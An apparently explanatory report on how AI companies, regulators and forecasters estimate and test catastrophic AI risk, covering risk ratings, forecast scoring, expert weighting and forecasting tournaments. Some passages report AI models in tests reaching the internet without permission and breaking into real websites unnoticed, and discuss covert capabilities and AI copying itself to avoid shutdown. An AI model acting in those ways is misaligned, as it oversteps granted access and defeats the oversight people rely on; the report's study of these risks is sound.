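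The wording of the sabotage rating has changed little. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 also rates the risk as "very low but not negligible". For a later model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated it "very low, but higher than for previous models" and added that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and found no new worrying alignment properties.

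The rating rose three weeks later. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers events up to 15 July and includes Model 2, an unreleased model more capable than any the company had released. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), Anthropic thought its arguments supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment but chose "low" because it had become more uncertain. The blogger was sceptical of these reports at first but now values them because they contain alarming information that Anthropic didn't have to disclose.

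Outsiders can also dispute a published assessment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research (METR, 2026).

Between February and August, Anthropic also changed the wording of its thresholds for automated AI research and for new kinds of weapon. It listed the changes in the August report, and a register needs this kind of open revision. But thezvi notes that the new weapons threshold is narrower, because it covers only models that can replace scarce human experts. He expects companies to change or get around any threshold that a model crosses without seeming harmful. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had already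 crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Numbers make such changes easier to judge. Koessler and colleagues describe how US regulators of rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast, then replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million. The old limits add up to 90 in a million, so the new rule was only slightly looser. Descriptions of what a model can do can't be added up and compared in this way.

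### Whether a verbal rating can be wrong

The ratings in Anthropic's February summary give no probability or period, so they are hard to check against events. If no AI model caused a catastrophe in the next ten years, that would fit a "very low" risk, but it would also fit a 5% risk. If a catastrophe did happen, Anthropic could reply that it had never called the risk negligible. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls the plain meaning of the term, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. It is more definite about the size of the harm from sabotage, giving the example of a rise of 50% or more in the likelihood of a global catastrophe.

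A single numerical estimate of a rare event is almost as hard to refute as a verbal one, but two people who both write "1% a year" at least mean the same thing. People can agree on a phrase while having different odds in mind. Sherman Kent, an American intelligence analyst, asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" in a report about an invasion of Yugoslavia. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

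The problem grows when an argument combines several verbal estimates. In August, Anthropic divided misalignment risk into parts and treated each part as the product of the probability that a kind of misalignment exists, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. It called severe, unknown misalignment across a wide range of situations "very unlikely", and considered catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 5%. If one in ten such models would cause a catastrophe unless stopped, and safeguards failed 40% of the time, the risk would be 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.2%. Another reader who accepted the same argument but took "very unlikely" to mean 0.5% would get 0.02%, a tenth of the first reader's estimate.

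The parts also depend on one another. Anthropic's first claim is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to carry out a harmful plan without anyone noticing. thezvi reports that Anthropic expects many of its other claims to fail if this one is false.

That dependence helps explain how greater uncertainty can raise a rating even when the argument stays the same. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if the argument holds and 3% if it doesn't. A company that is 95% confident in the argument should put the overall risk at about 0.25%. If its confidence drops to 85%, its estimate should more than double, to about 0.54%. Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low" may therefore have been correct. But readers can't tell from these labels how much confidence Anthropic lost, or how much more it would have to lose before the rating became "moderate".

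The overall rating is nearly impossible to refute, but some of the claims supporting it can be refuted. In February, Anthropic listed automatic filters among its main protections against weapons misuse, with exemptions for users it had vetted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the company's disclosure in August that the filters had been off for its contractors for eleven months. Anyone who had relied on the February description would have reason to reconsider the rating, even though no attack is known to have followed.

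thezvi finds similar evidence against the claim that Anthropic would notice misbehaving models. In one set of tests, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents. The company found out only through a later review, which it began after events at OpenAI.

The simplest improvement would be to attach a probability range to each word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, uses "very unlikely" only for probabilities of 10% or less. An AI company would need a much finer scale, because a 9% chance of catastrophe is far more than most people would call very low. It could define "very low" as less than 0.1% a year, for example, and "low" as 0.1% to 1%. The ratings would still be rough, but readers could compare them with a risk threshold and with other companies' ratings.

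### OpenAI's tiers and the legal duties

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets its obligations under California's frontier AI law and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It is still developing an approach to harmful manipulation. The harms it considers include single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage. These thresholds are definite enough for a register, since people could usually agree whether such an incident had happened.

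OpenAI expresses the results in three tiers. A model reaches the second cyber tier if it removes the obstacles that keep small groups from attacking on a large scale, for instance by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. The tiers describe what a model can do, but they don't show how likely OpenAI thinks a billion-dollar attack is. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having reached a tier when the company could not rule it out.

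Before release, OpenAI writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and lists foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. The list resembles the assumptions in a register entry. If the company reviewed it every few months and recorded which conditions had changed, it would learn something about its own judgement even if nothing went wrong.

The EU's AI Act requires rules for the most capable general-purpose models to take account of how severe and how probable the risks are. The Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the Act, implements this by requiring signatories to estimate both for each major risk. Signatories may use numbers or categories such as "moderate", and they report the results to the EU's AI Office. The Office can therefore compare estimates from different companies, but this will be hard if some use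 percentages and others use categories.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release new frontier models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they have communicated to the state's Office of Emergency Services, they must also send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using models inside the company. Internal use matters because a company's staff may work with a model for months before the public hears of it. But the summaries sent to the Office are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot learn from them directly. The law also leaves the method of assessment to the company.

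These laws do set a reporting schedule and create a dated record held outside the company. Either regulator could make that record more useful without judging whether a company's probability is right. It could ask for the same few items each time: the event, the period, the range, the main assumptions, and what has changed since the last report.

### Numbers and false authority

A common objection to early estimates is that putting a number on a guess makes it look more scientific than it is. Koessler and colleagues worry that companies could exploit the uncertainty in risk estimation to produce the results they want, with "an added veneer of plausibility". Their proposed remedies include checks by regulators and a wider range of assessors, some from outside the company. A company could also ask different people to estimate different steps, which would make it harder for any one assessor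 to steer the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might judge how much an AI model helps with obtaining the material and another how much it helps with releasing it.

The *Reactor Safety Study* shows that risk estimates can mislead the public even when nobody acts in bad faith. The study described many of the uncertainties in its main text, but the public debate centred on a short summary with striking comparisons. An AI company that publishes "0.3%" should expect people to quote the figure without its range. Verbal ratings don't avoid this problem, because "very low" is just as easy to quote, sounds at least as reassuring and is harder for a critic to disprove.

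Decisions need not depend on risk estimates at first, which is the best reply to the objection. Anthropic's pilot report and the NRC's trial of its safety goals both gave people practice while other rules still governed decisions, so poor estimates would not have led anyone to approve a model or a reactor. An AI company could likewise use capability thresholds to decide on releases and record risk estimates alongside them for a few years.

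One weakness of this kind of practice is that people may estimate differently once something depends on the result. Staff have little reason to understate a risk when nobody will act on the figure, but they may feel pressure to do so when it could delay a product. Early entries in a register can help detect this. Suppose a company estimates the uplift from ten models before any limit applies, and its figures range from 0.3 to 3 percentage points. A regulator then introduces a limit of 1 point, and the next ten estimates all fall between 0.7 and 0.95. The company may have improved its safeguards, but the regulator would have good reason to ask for the assumptions behind each new figure and compare them with the earlier ones.

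## Testing estimates against what happened

Once some of the events in a register have happened, or their dates have passed, a company can score its estimates. Weather forecasters and banks do this routinely. Scoring works well for frequent events, but a company has to test its estimate of a catastrophe indirectly.

### Scoring a set of forecasts

Checking calibration takes many forecasts. If a well-calibrated team gives each of 50 unrelated events a 10% chance, five should happen on average, but anything from two to eight would be unremarkable.

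Good calibration doesn't make a forecaster useful. If 40% of the events in a register usually happen, a team could write 40% next to every one of them and be perfectly calibrated without showing anyone which to expect. The Brier score takes account of this. For each event, the scorer writes 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, subtracts the stated probability and squares the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares, so a lower score is better. Someone who is always certain and always right scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Two invented teams might score as follows:

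| Event within a year | Happened | Team A | Squared error | Team B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A way round the model's filters appears online | Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 40% | 0.36 |
| A rival's model gets a higher score on Cybench | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 40% | 0.36 |
| A police report names the model in a ransomware case | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| A customer loses $1 million in an attack that used the model | No | 20% | 0.04 | 40% | 0.16 |
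| A regulator orders new safeguards | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| **Brier score** | | | **0.062** | | **0.24** |

Two of the five events happened, so Team B's 40% matches the overall frequency. Team A still does much better, because it gave the highest probabilities to the two events that happened.

The Brier score is a poor guide to estimates of rare events. Suppose the true yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and a team puts it at 0.1%. On average, the team's score will be worse than that of a correct 1% forecast by the square of the error, about 0.00008. That difference is too small to notice in a register, although the estimate is ten times too low. The logarithmic score, which uses the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, separates the two forecasts better. If the disaster happens, a forecast of 1% gets a penalty of 4.6 and a forecast of 0.1% gets 6.9.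 In years without a disaster, however, both penalties are close to zero.

### Weighting experts by their record

SaferAI gave its nine cybersecurity experts equal weight. In the 1980s Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, describe how it works. Experts answer the study's questions and a set of seed questions from the same field. They don't know the answers to the seed questions, but the organisers do or soon will. One panel on food poisoning had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

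For each question, an expert gives a middle value and a range that should have a 90% chance of containing the truth. The organisers then calculate two scores. The accuracy score is roughly the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly by chance. If three of ten true values fall outside an expert's ranges, that probability is about 7%. If seven do, it is about one in 100,000. Experts could avoid misses by giving enormous ranges, so the information score is higher for narrower ones.

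An expert's weight is proportional to their accuracy score multiplied by their information score, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff get no weight. Suppose one expert scores 0.4 for accuracy and 1 for information, and another scores 0.1 and 2. Their products are 0.4 and 0.2, so the more accurate expert gets two-thirds of the weight. A third expert who gives very narrow ranges but scores 0.0001 for accuracy falls below the cutoff and gets no weight.

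Colson and Cooke compared these weights with equal weights in 33 professional studies. Performance weights did better in 32 when scored on the same seed questions that had set the weights. That test favours performance weights, so they also set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and scored the results on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights still did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

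Performance weighting has the advantage because it produces narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the average accuracy score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, where a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. The more definite answers are worth the small loss of accuracy when decision-makers are choosing between safeguards. This is less clearly so when they are checking a risk against a threshold, because a range that is too narrow could hide the possibility that the risk is above the limit.

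*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticises some of the earlier validation work for judging the methods by the same formula that sets the weights, and on the same questions. The split tests avoid reusing the questions. On the use of the same formula, Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies in which the performance-weighted middle value was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74% of held-out predictions. The formula does not use closeness to the truth, so this result was not built into the method.

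Cooke and colleagues also tested whether the best experts were merely lucky. They repeatedly shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel. If luck explained the differences, the gap between good and bad experts should have been about as wide in the shuffled panels as in the real ones, but it was far wider in the real ones. Colson and Cooke (2018) report in *Expert elicitation* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate. A company that relies on a single specialist will therefore probably get badly calibrated ranges.

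Even a study without seed questions can avoid the common mistake of averaging the ends of experts' ranges. If one expert puts a quantity between 0 and 1 and another puts it between 10 and 11, this gives 5 to 6, which both consider very unlikely. Cooke and colleagues recommend combining the full distributions instead, which keeps both possibilities, and SaferAI's simulation already does this.

A panel on AI-enabled crime could use seed questions such as how many victims ransomware gangs will name on their websites next quarter. But one surprising AI model could make an expert wrong on ten such questions at once, and the standard score would count these as ten separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this kind of dependence between questions.

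Organisers can also give seed questions to language models. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Cooke's weights identified unreliable models in a panel and gave the best overall balance of accuracy, calibration and robustness, though not the best result on every measure. Such questions could be a useful check on estimators like SaferAI's, provided the answers are new. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) casts doubt on claims that language models match the best human forecasters, because the tests used questions that had already resolved and information about the outcomes can leak into the tests.

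### Backtesting and quiet years

Backtesting means comparing a risk model's past predictions with what happened. Banks have done it under international rules since the 1990s. Each day, a bank calculates a threshold that its trading losses should exceed on only one day in 100. A year has about 250 trading days, so losses should exceed the threshold about 2.5 times a year. The Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank regulators, sorts the results into three zones, often called the traffic light. The last two columns below give the probability of landing in each zone for a correct model and for one whose threshold is exceeded twice as often as it should be.

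| Days over the limit | Zone | Correct model | Limit fails twice as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 0.03% | 3% |

In the green zone, the regulator takes no action. In the yellow zone, it usually makes the bank hold more capital unless the bank can explain the losses. In the red zone, it presumes that the model is wrong. The test is good at catching terrible models, but even with 250 observations a year it often passes a model that understates the frequency of large losses by half.

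An estimate of the yearly risk of catastrophe can be checked against only one observation a year, so a test with 250 observations would take 250 years. Suppose one team puts the yearly risk at 1% and another at 10%. The probability of five years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.99⁵, or 95%, if the first team is right, and 0.9⁵, or 59%, if the second is. After five such years, someone who initially thought the two teams equally likely to be right should give the first team a 62% chance of being right. Each year without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in the first team's favor by only 1.1 (0.99 divided by 0.9), so it would take 32 such years to reach odds of 20 to 1.

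Five years without an event are no more informative for someone who isn't comparing particular estimates. At the usual 95% confidence level, they rule out only yearly risks above 45%. These calculations also assume that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe of a technology whose leading models are replaced within months.

A disaster would tell the teams apart much faster. The probability of at least one disaster in five years is 5% under the first team's estimate and 41% under the second's, so a disaster in that time would favour the second team's estimate by about 8 to 1.

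### Testing the earlier steps

Researchers can test forecasts of earlier steps in the risk model instead of waiting for a disaster. Nobody can check within a few years whether the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.3%, but researchers can check a forecast that a language model will help a quarter of novices complete certain laboratory work. Murray and colleagues suggest using the risk model to find the largest sources of uncertainty and directing new evaluations there.

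A test is of little use if its result wouldn't change anyone's mind. METR (2025) asked experts and superforecasters which results would make them expect AI to accelerate AI research. Both groups thought above-human scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, would not be very informative, because many already expected such scores by 2027. Results on open-ended, month-long projects would be more informative.

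The fullest trial of this approach in AI comes from biology. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks relevant to reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to two groups. One could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models from summer 2025, some without their usual biosecurity safeguards. Before the results were in, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete the three core tasks:

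| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected the language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. Only about five people succeeded in one group and four in the other, so the trial could have failed to detect a modest benefit. But if the true success rate with language models had been 27%, about 20 people in that group would have been expected to succeed. Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, possibly because they underrate how hard their own work is for beginners, although the groups of forecasters were too small to be sure of the ranking.

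The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the results; 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In a risk model that multiplies the probabilities of each step, cutting the novices' success rate to a fifth would cut the risk from novices to a fifth. The forecasters' smaller change may be reasonable, because the 0.3% also covered laboratory accidents and skilled attackers, and they expected language models to improve before 2028.

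Parry and colleagues also asked how different results from a repeat of the trial would change the estimates. If 25% succeeded with language models and 5% without, the median estimate of the risk would be 0.7%. Such answers make explicit the assumed link between laboratory skill and outbreaks, which the trial can't test.

The main weakness of testing the earlier steps in a risk estimate is that it leaves the later steps as uncertain as before. A company can find out whether it judged novices' skill correctly and still be wrong about how many people would try to cause an outbreak, or how far a disease would spread. A failed test is more informative than a successful one because it identifies a figure that needs correcting.

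### How well people have forecast AI

The largest test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 specialists and superforecasters. Participants spent four months forecasting threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, 2025). They answered 172 questions, of which 38 have resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

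The participants underestimated AI progress. Language models scored well above what most of them had expected on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and the understanding of long texts. AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across all four results, superforecasters had given the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. These underestimates all had the same cause, faster progress in language models than expected, so they are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than four independent mistakes would be.

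Participants underestimated some technologies but overestimated others. They expected the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity to fall much further than it did, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend. A company with a register could therefore enter a simple trend forecast next to its experts' figure and later check whether the experts' figure was more accurate.

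*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt began in 2021, in which forecasters twice underestimated progress on AI tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, shows how such a mistake affects a risk estimate. In the study, 46 specialists and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong.

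Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, at least five years earlier. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that o3 scored 43.8% on the test, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The participants had estimated that the risk would be five times higher once AI reached that level, so their 0.3% estimate no longer applied.

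Forecasters expected AI to pass the written test later than it did, but the laboratory trial showed that they expected it to help novices there too early. These are neighbouring steps in a risk model, so the opposite errors can cancel out and make the total look right even though both steps were wrong. This is a good reason to score each step separately.

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Late that year, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. As a reader commented under the article, 33% was only five of the 15 problems, so one or two lucky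 solutions would have made a large difference.

The panel's spring 2026 survey asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes 80% of the time. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model on 8 May, at 3 hours and 6 minutes. In less than three weeks, the longest horizon had grown by most of the amount that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

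Forecasters who follow AI closely have done better on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey of 421 people, most with some experience in AI and half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts for the end of 2025 included these:

| Measure | When surveyed | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (research tasks, human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
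| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The worst of these test forecasts was for Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber study. A modeller who used the forecast of 62% to estimate the likely risk at the end of 2025 would have read the wrong part of the experts' curve, even if the curve itself was right. The forecasters were also less accurate about effects in the world. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "high", and it did. That decision depended partly on OpenAI's own caution, so it is a less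 certain guide to the danger than a test result.

### Whether a record survives the next model

Forecasters' overconfidence may be a lasting habit, as Cooke's shuffled panels suggest, but the direction of their errors depends on the question. If a company raised all its forecasters' estimates because experts kept underrating AI, it could make some of those estimates worse. That correction would have improved the forecast for the virology test but worsened the one for the laboratory trial.

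The models also change faster than a record can build up. In the year that the 421 forecasters were trying to predict, the best Cybench score more than doubled. A company may have had few or no incidents in a year when its model could solve a third of the tasks, and be about to release one that can solve four-fifths. The laboratory trial has the same problem, since it measured models from summer 2025. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices to succeed with language models if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030, but only a new trial can check those forecasts.

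Some forecasters deal with this by revising on a schedule. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI companies would rather lay off all their human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. One forecaster's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months, partly because of data from new models. The dates changed only slightly in the project's next revision, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026). Forecasters therefore have to repeat the work to find out whether an estimate still holds, since it can go out of date within a quarter.

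The relationship between ability and harm may carry over to new models, but the company needs to test it on each one. Suppose models scoring 35%, 50% and 65% on a hacking test broke into 5%, 10% and 20% of a set of practice networks. The success rate doubles with every 15 points, so the company predicts that its next model, which scores 80%, will break into 40%. If the model breaks into 42%, the company has some reason to keep relying on this pattern. If it breaks into 75%, the company should discard the pattern and any risk estimate that depends on it, even though the pattern fitted every earlier model.

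A successful prediction supports the curve only near the abilities already tested. A more capable model might find a method that none of the earlier ones could use, and its success rate could then jump. The company should therefore trust an estimate for a slightly better model more than one for a model far beyond its predecessors. It could widen the range of its estimates as the gap in ability grows.

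### From short questions to rare harms

Forecasters with an excellent record on yearly questions may have no special insight into catastrophes. The persuasion tournament was partly an attempt to find out whether they do. The Forecasting Research Institute found that correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their long-run risk estimates were all close to zero. If the most accurate participants had agreed about the risks to humanity by 2100, others would have had some reason to adopt their view.

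The biology forecasts showed a similar pattern. The 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial put the yearly risk of a large outbreak at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group of 77. Disagreement within the group was much larger, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more.

Forecasting skill may still be useful for rare harms despite these results. Nobody knows which of the long-run estimates is right, so the researchers could measure only whether accurate participants agreed with each other. Many of the 38 questions also concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which is why predicting no change did so well. Participants could score well on those questions by cautiously predicting little change, which would be the wrong habit if future risk is unlike the past.

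The same difficulty arises in testing AI systems that make forecasts. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions in ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting, have resolved, mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in how AI forecasts compare with them, but records of human forecasts have the same gap.

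A good record is still a reason to trust someone's estimates of the steps that resemble the questions they got right. A company could give more weight to the best forecasters of test scores when predicting future scores, and use a different group, with its own seed questions, to estimate the number of attackers. It would have no comparable basis for weighting anyone's estimate of the final catastrophe. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, when its organisers can check whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight.

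## Comparing estimates by independent teams

Several teams can test an estimate of catastrophic risk within months, before any disaster, by assessing the same system separately and comparing their figures. Suppose five teams put an AI model's uplift at between 0.2 and 4 percentage points, and the limit is 1 point. The decision would then depend on which team the company hired, so no single figure should settle it. Close agreement would be reassuring, but all the teams could still be wrong.

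### Seven teams and one chemical plant

Safety engineers in Europe have compared independent teams' risk estimates for chemical plants. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one benchmark around 1990 and coordinated another, ASSURANCE, with Denmark's Risø National Laboratory from 1998 to 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes how seven teams from six countries analysed a plant that stored ammonia, a toxic gas. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams had the same documents, one site visit and a chance to question the staff.

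All seven teams identified the most important accidents, and six calculated how often each would happen. Their estimates differed widely. One team expected the connection between a truck and its unloading arm to fail once in 270 years, and another once in almost 7 million years. The organisers then specified some facts that the teams had interpreted differently, and the teams recalculated. The table shows the highest estimate divided by the lowest in each round.

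| Accident | First round | After shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurised tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| Ship's unloading connection fails | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading connection fails | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Most of the disagreement about the 10-inch pipe came from how the teams described the problem. One team assumed 100 metres of pipe in use for 20 hours a year, while others assumed 800 or 900 metres in use all year. The highest estimate came from a team that considered only 10 metres but included damage from outside, which dominated its total. Some teams also took different failure rates from the same data source.

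Shared facts helped much less with the truck connection. One team had divided the failure into four causes, such as the truck moving by accident, and had data for only one. Its guesses for the other three made up most of its total, and without that team the spread would have been about 40. But that team's estimate was not necessarily wrong, since the other teams may have left out causes that matter. AI risk models have the same problem on a larger scale, because most of their steps rely on guesses.

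Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly one or two orders of magnitude, except for the truck connection. That understates the differences, since the estimates for the ship's connection still differed by a factor of 615. The spread grew for the truck's tank because one team raised its estimate more than 600-fold.

The teams also disagreed about how much harm an accident would do. Some took "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all the ammonia escaped at once, others that the outer concrete wall held it, and one team that 40% of the roof broke. Estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate from the water after a spill from a ship ranged from 8% to 60%. A better definition could not fix this second disagreement, because it came from poor knowledge of the physics.

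### When the differences change a decision

The teams' analyses were much more useful for deciding how close people could live to new plants than to existing ones. Dutch planners based these decisions on limits to the yearly risk of death. For existing plants the limit was one in 100,000, and the teams' average estimates of where that boundary lay ranged from 125 to 1,310 metres from the plant. For new plants the limit was one in a million, and the estimates ranged only from 820 to 1,676 metres.

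The teams' estimates differed widely but led to the same conclusion under a limit for accidents that kill many people. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the estimates of the number of people affected ran from 20 to 2,000. The limit was 10, so every team that made the calculation found the plant unacceptable. The organisers had made agreement easier by inventing a denser population than the one around the real plant. But an AI regulator could still act before teams have settled their differences if all their estimates fall on the same side of a limit.

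The seventh team counted how many independent things would have to go wrong before each accident, rather than calculating frequencies. It put a truck's tank bursting among the most likely accidents, whereas the other six teams had all put it among the least likely in the first round. Counting barriers doesn't show how often each one fails. An AI company makes a similar argument when it lists its safeguards without estimating how often attackers get past them.

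A single team's range is a poor substitute for comparing estimates from independent teams. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, in which each team's error range was much narrower than the spread of the teams' best guesses. A company that publishes one team's range may therefore be leaving out most of the uncertainty.

### A debate about AI catastrophe

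In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The eleven concerned participants were specialists, recommended by staff of the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives these median forecasts:

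| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after eight weeks | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

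The participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end, and many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments. The institute had chosen people for their disagreement, so the gap doesn't indicate how far an ordinary panel would differ, but it does show that eight weeks of discussion can leave most of a disagreement in place. The study later appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025).

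The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people at everything, how often it would develop goals that might lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. They did not disagree about whether powerful AI would arrive this century. Misunderstanding was probably not the main cause of their disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups had different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated.

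Participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer would, on average, close the 22.7-point gap by only about 1.2 percentage points. Questions about near-term economic effects and many measures of AI progress would close it by even less. The two groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power.

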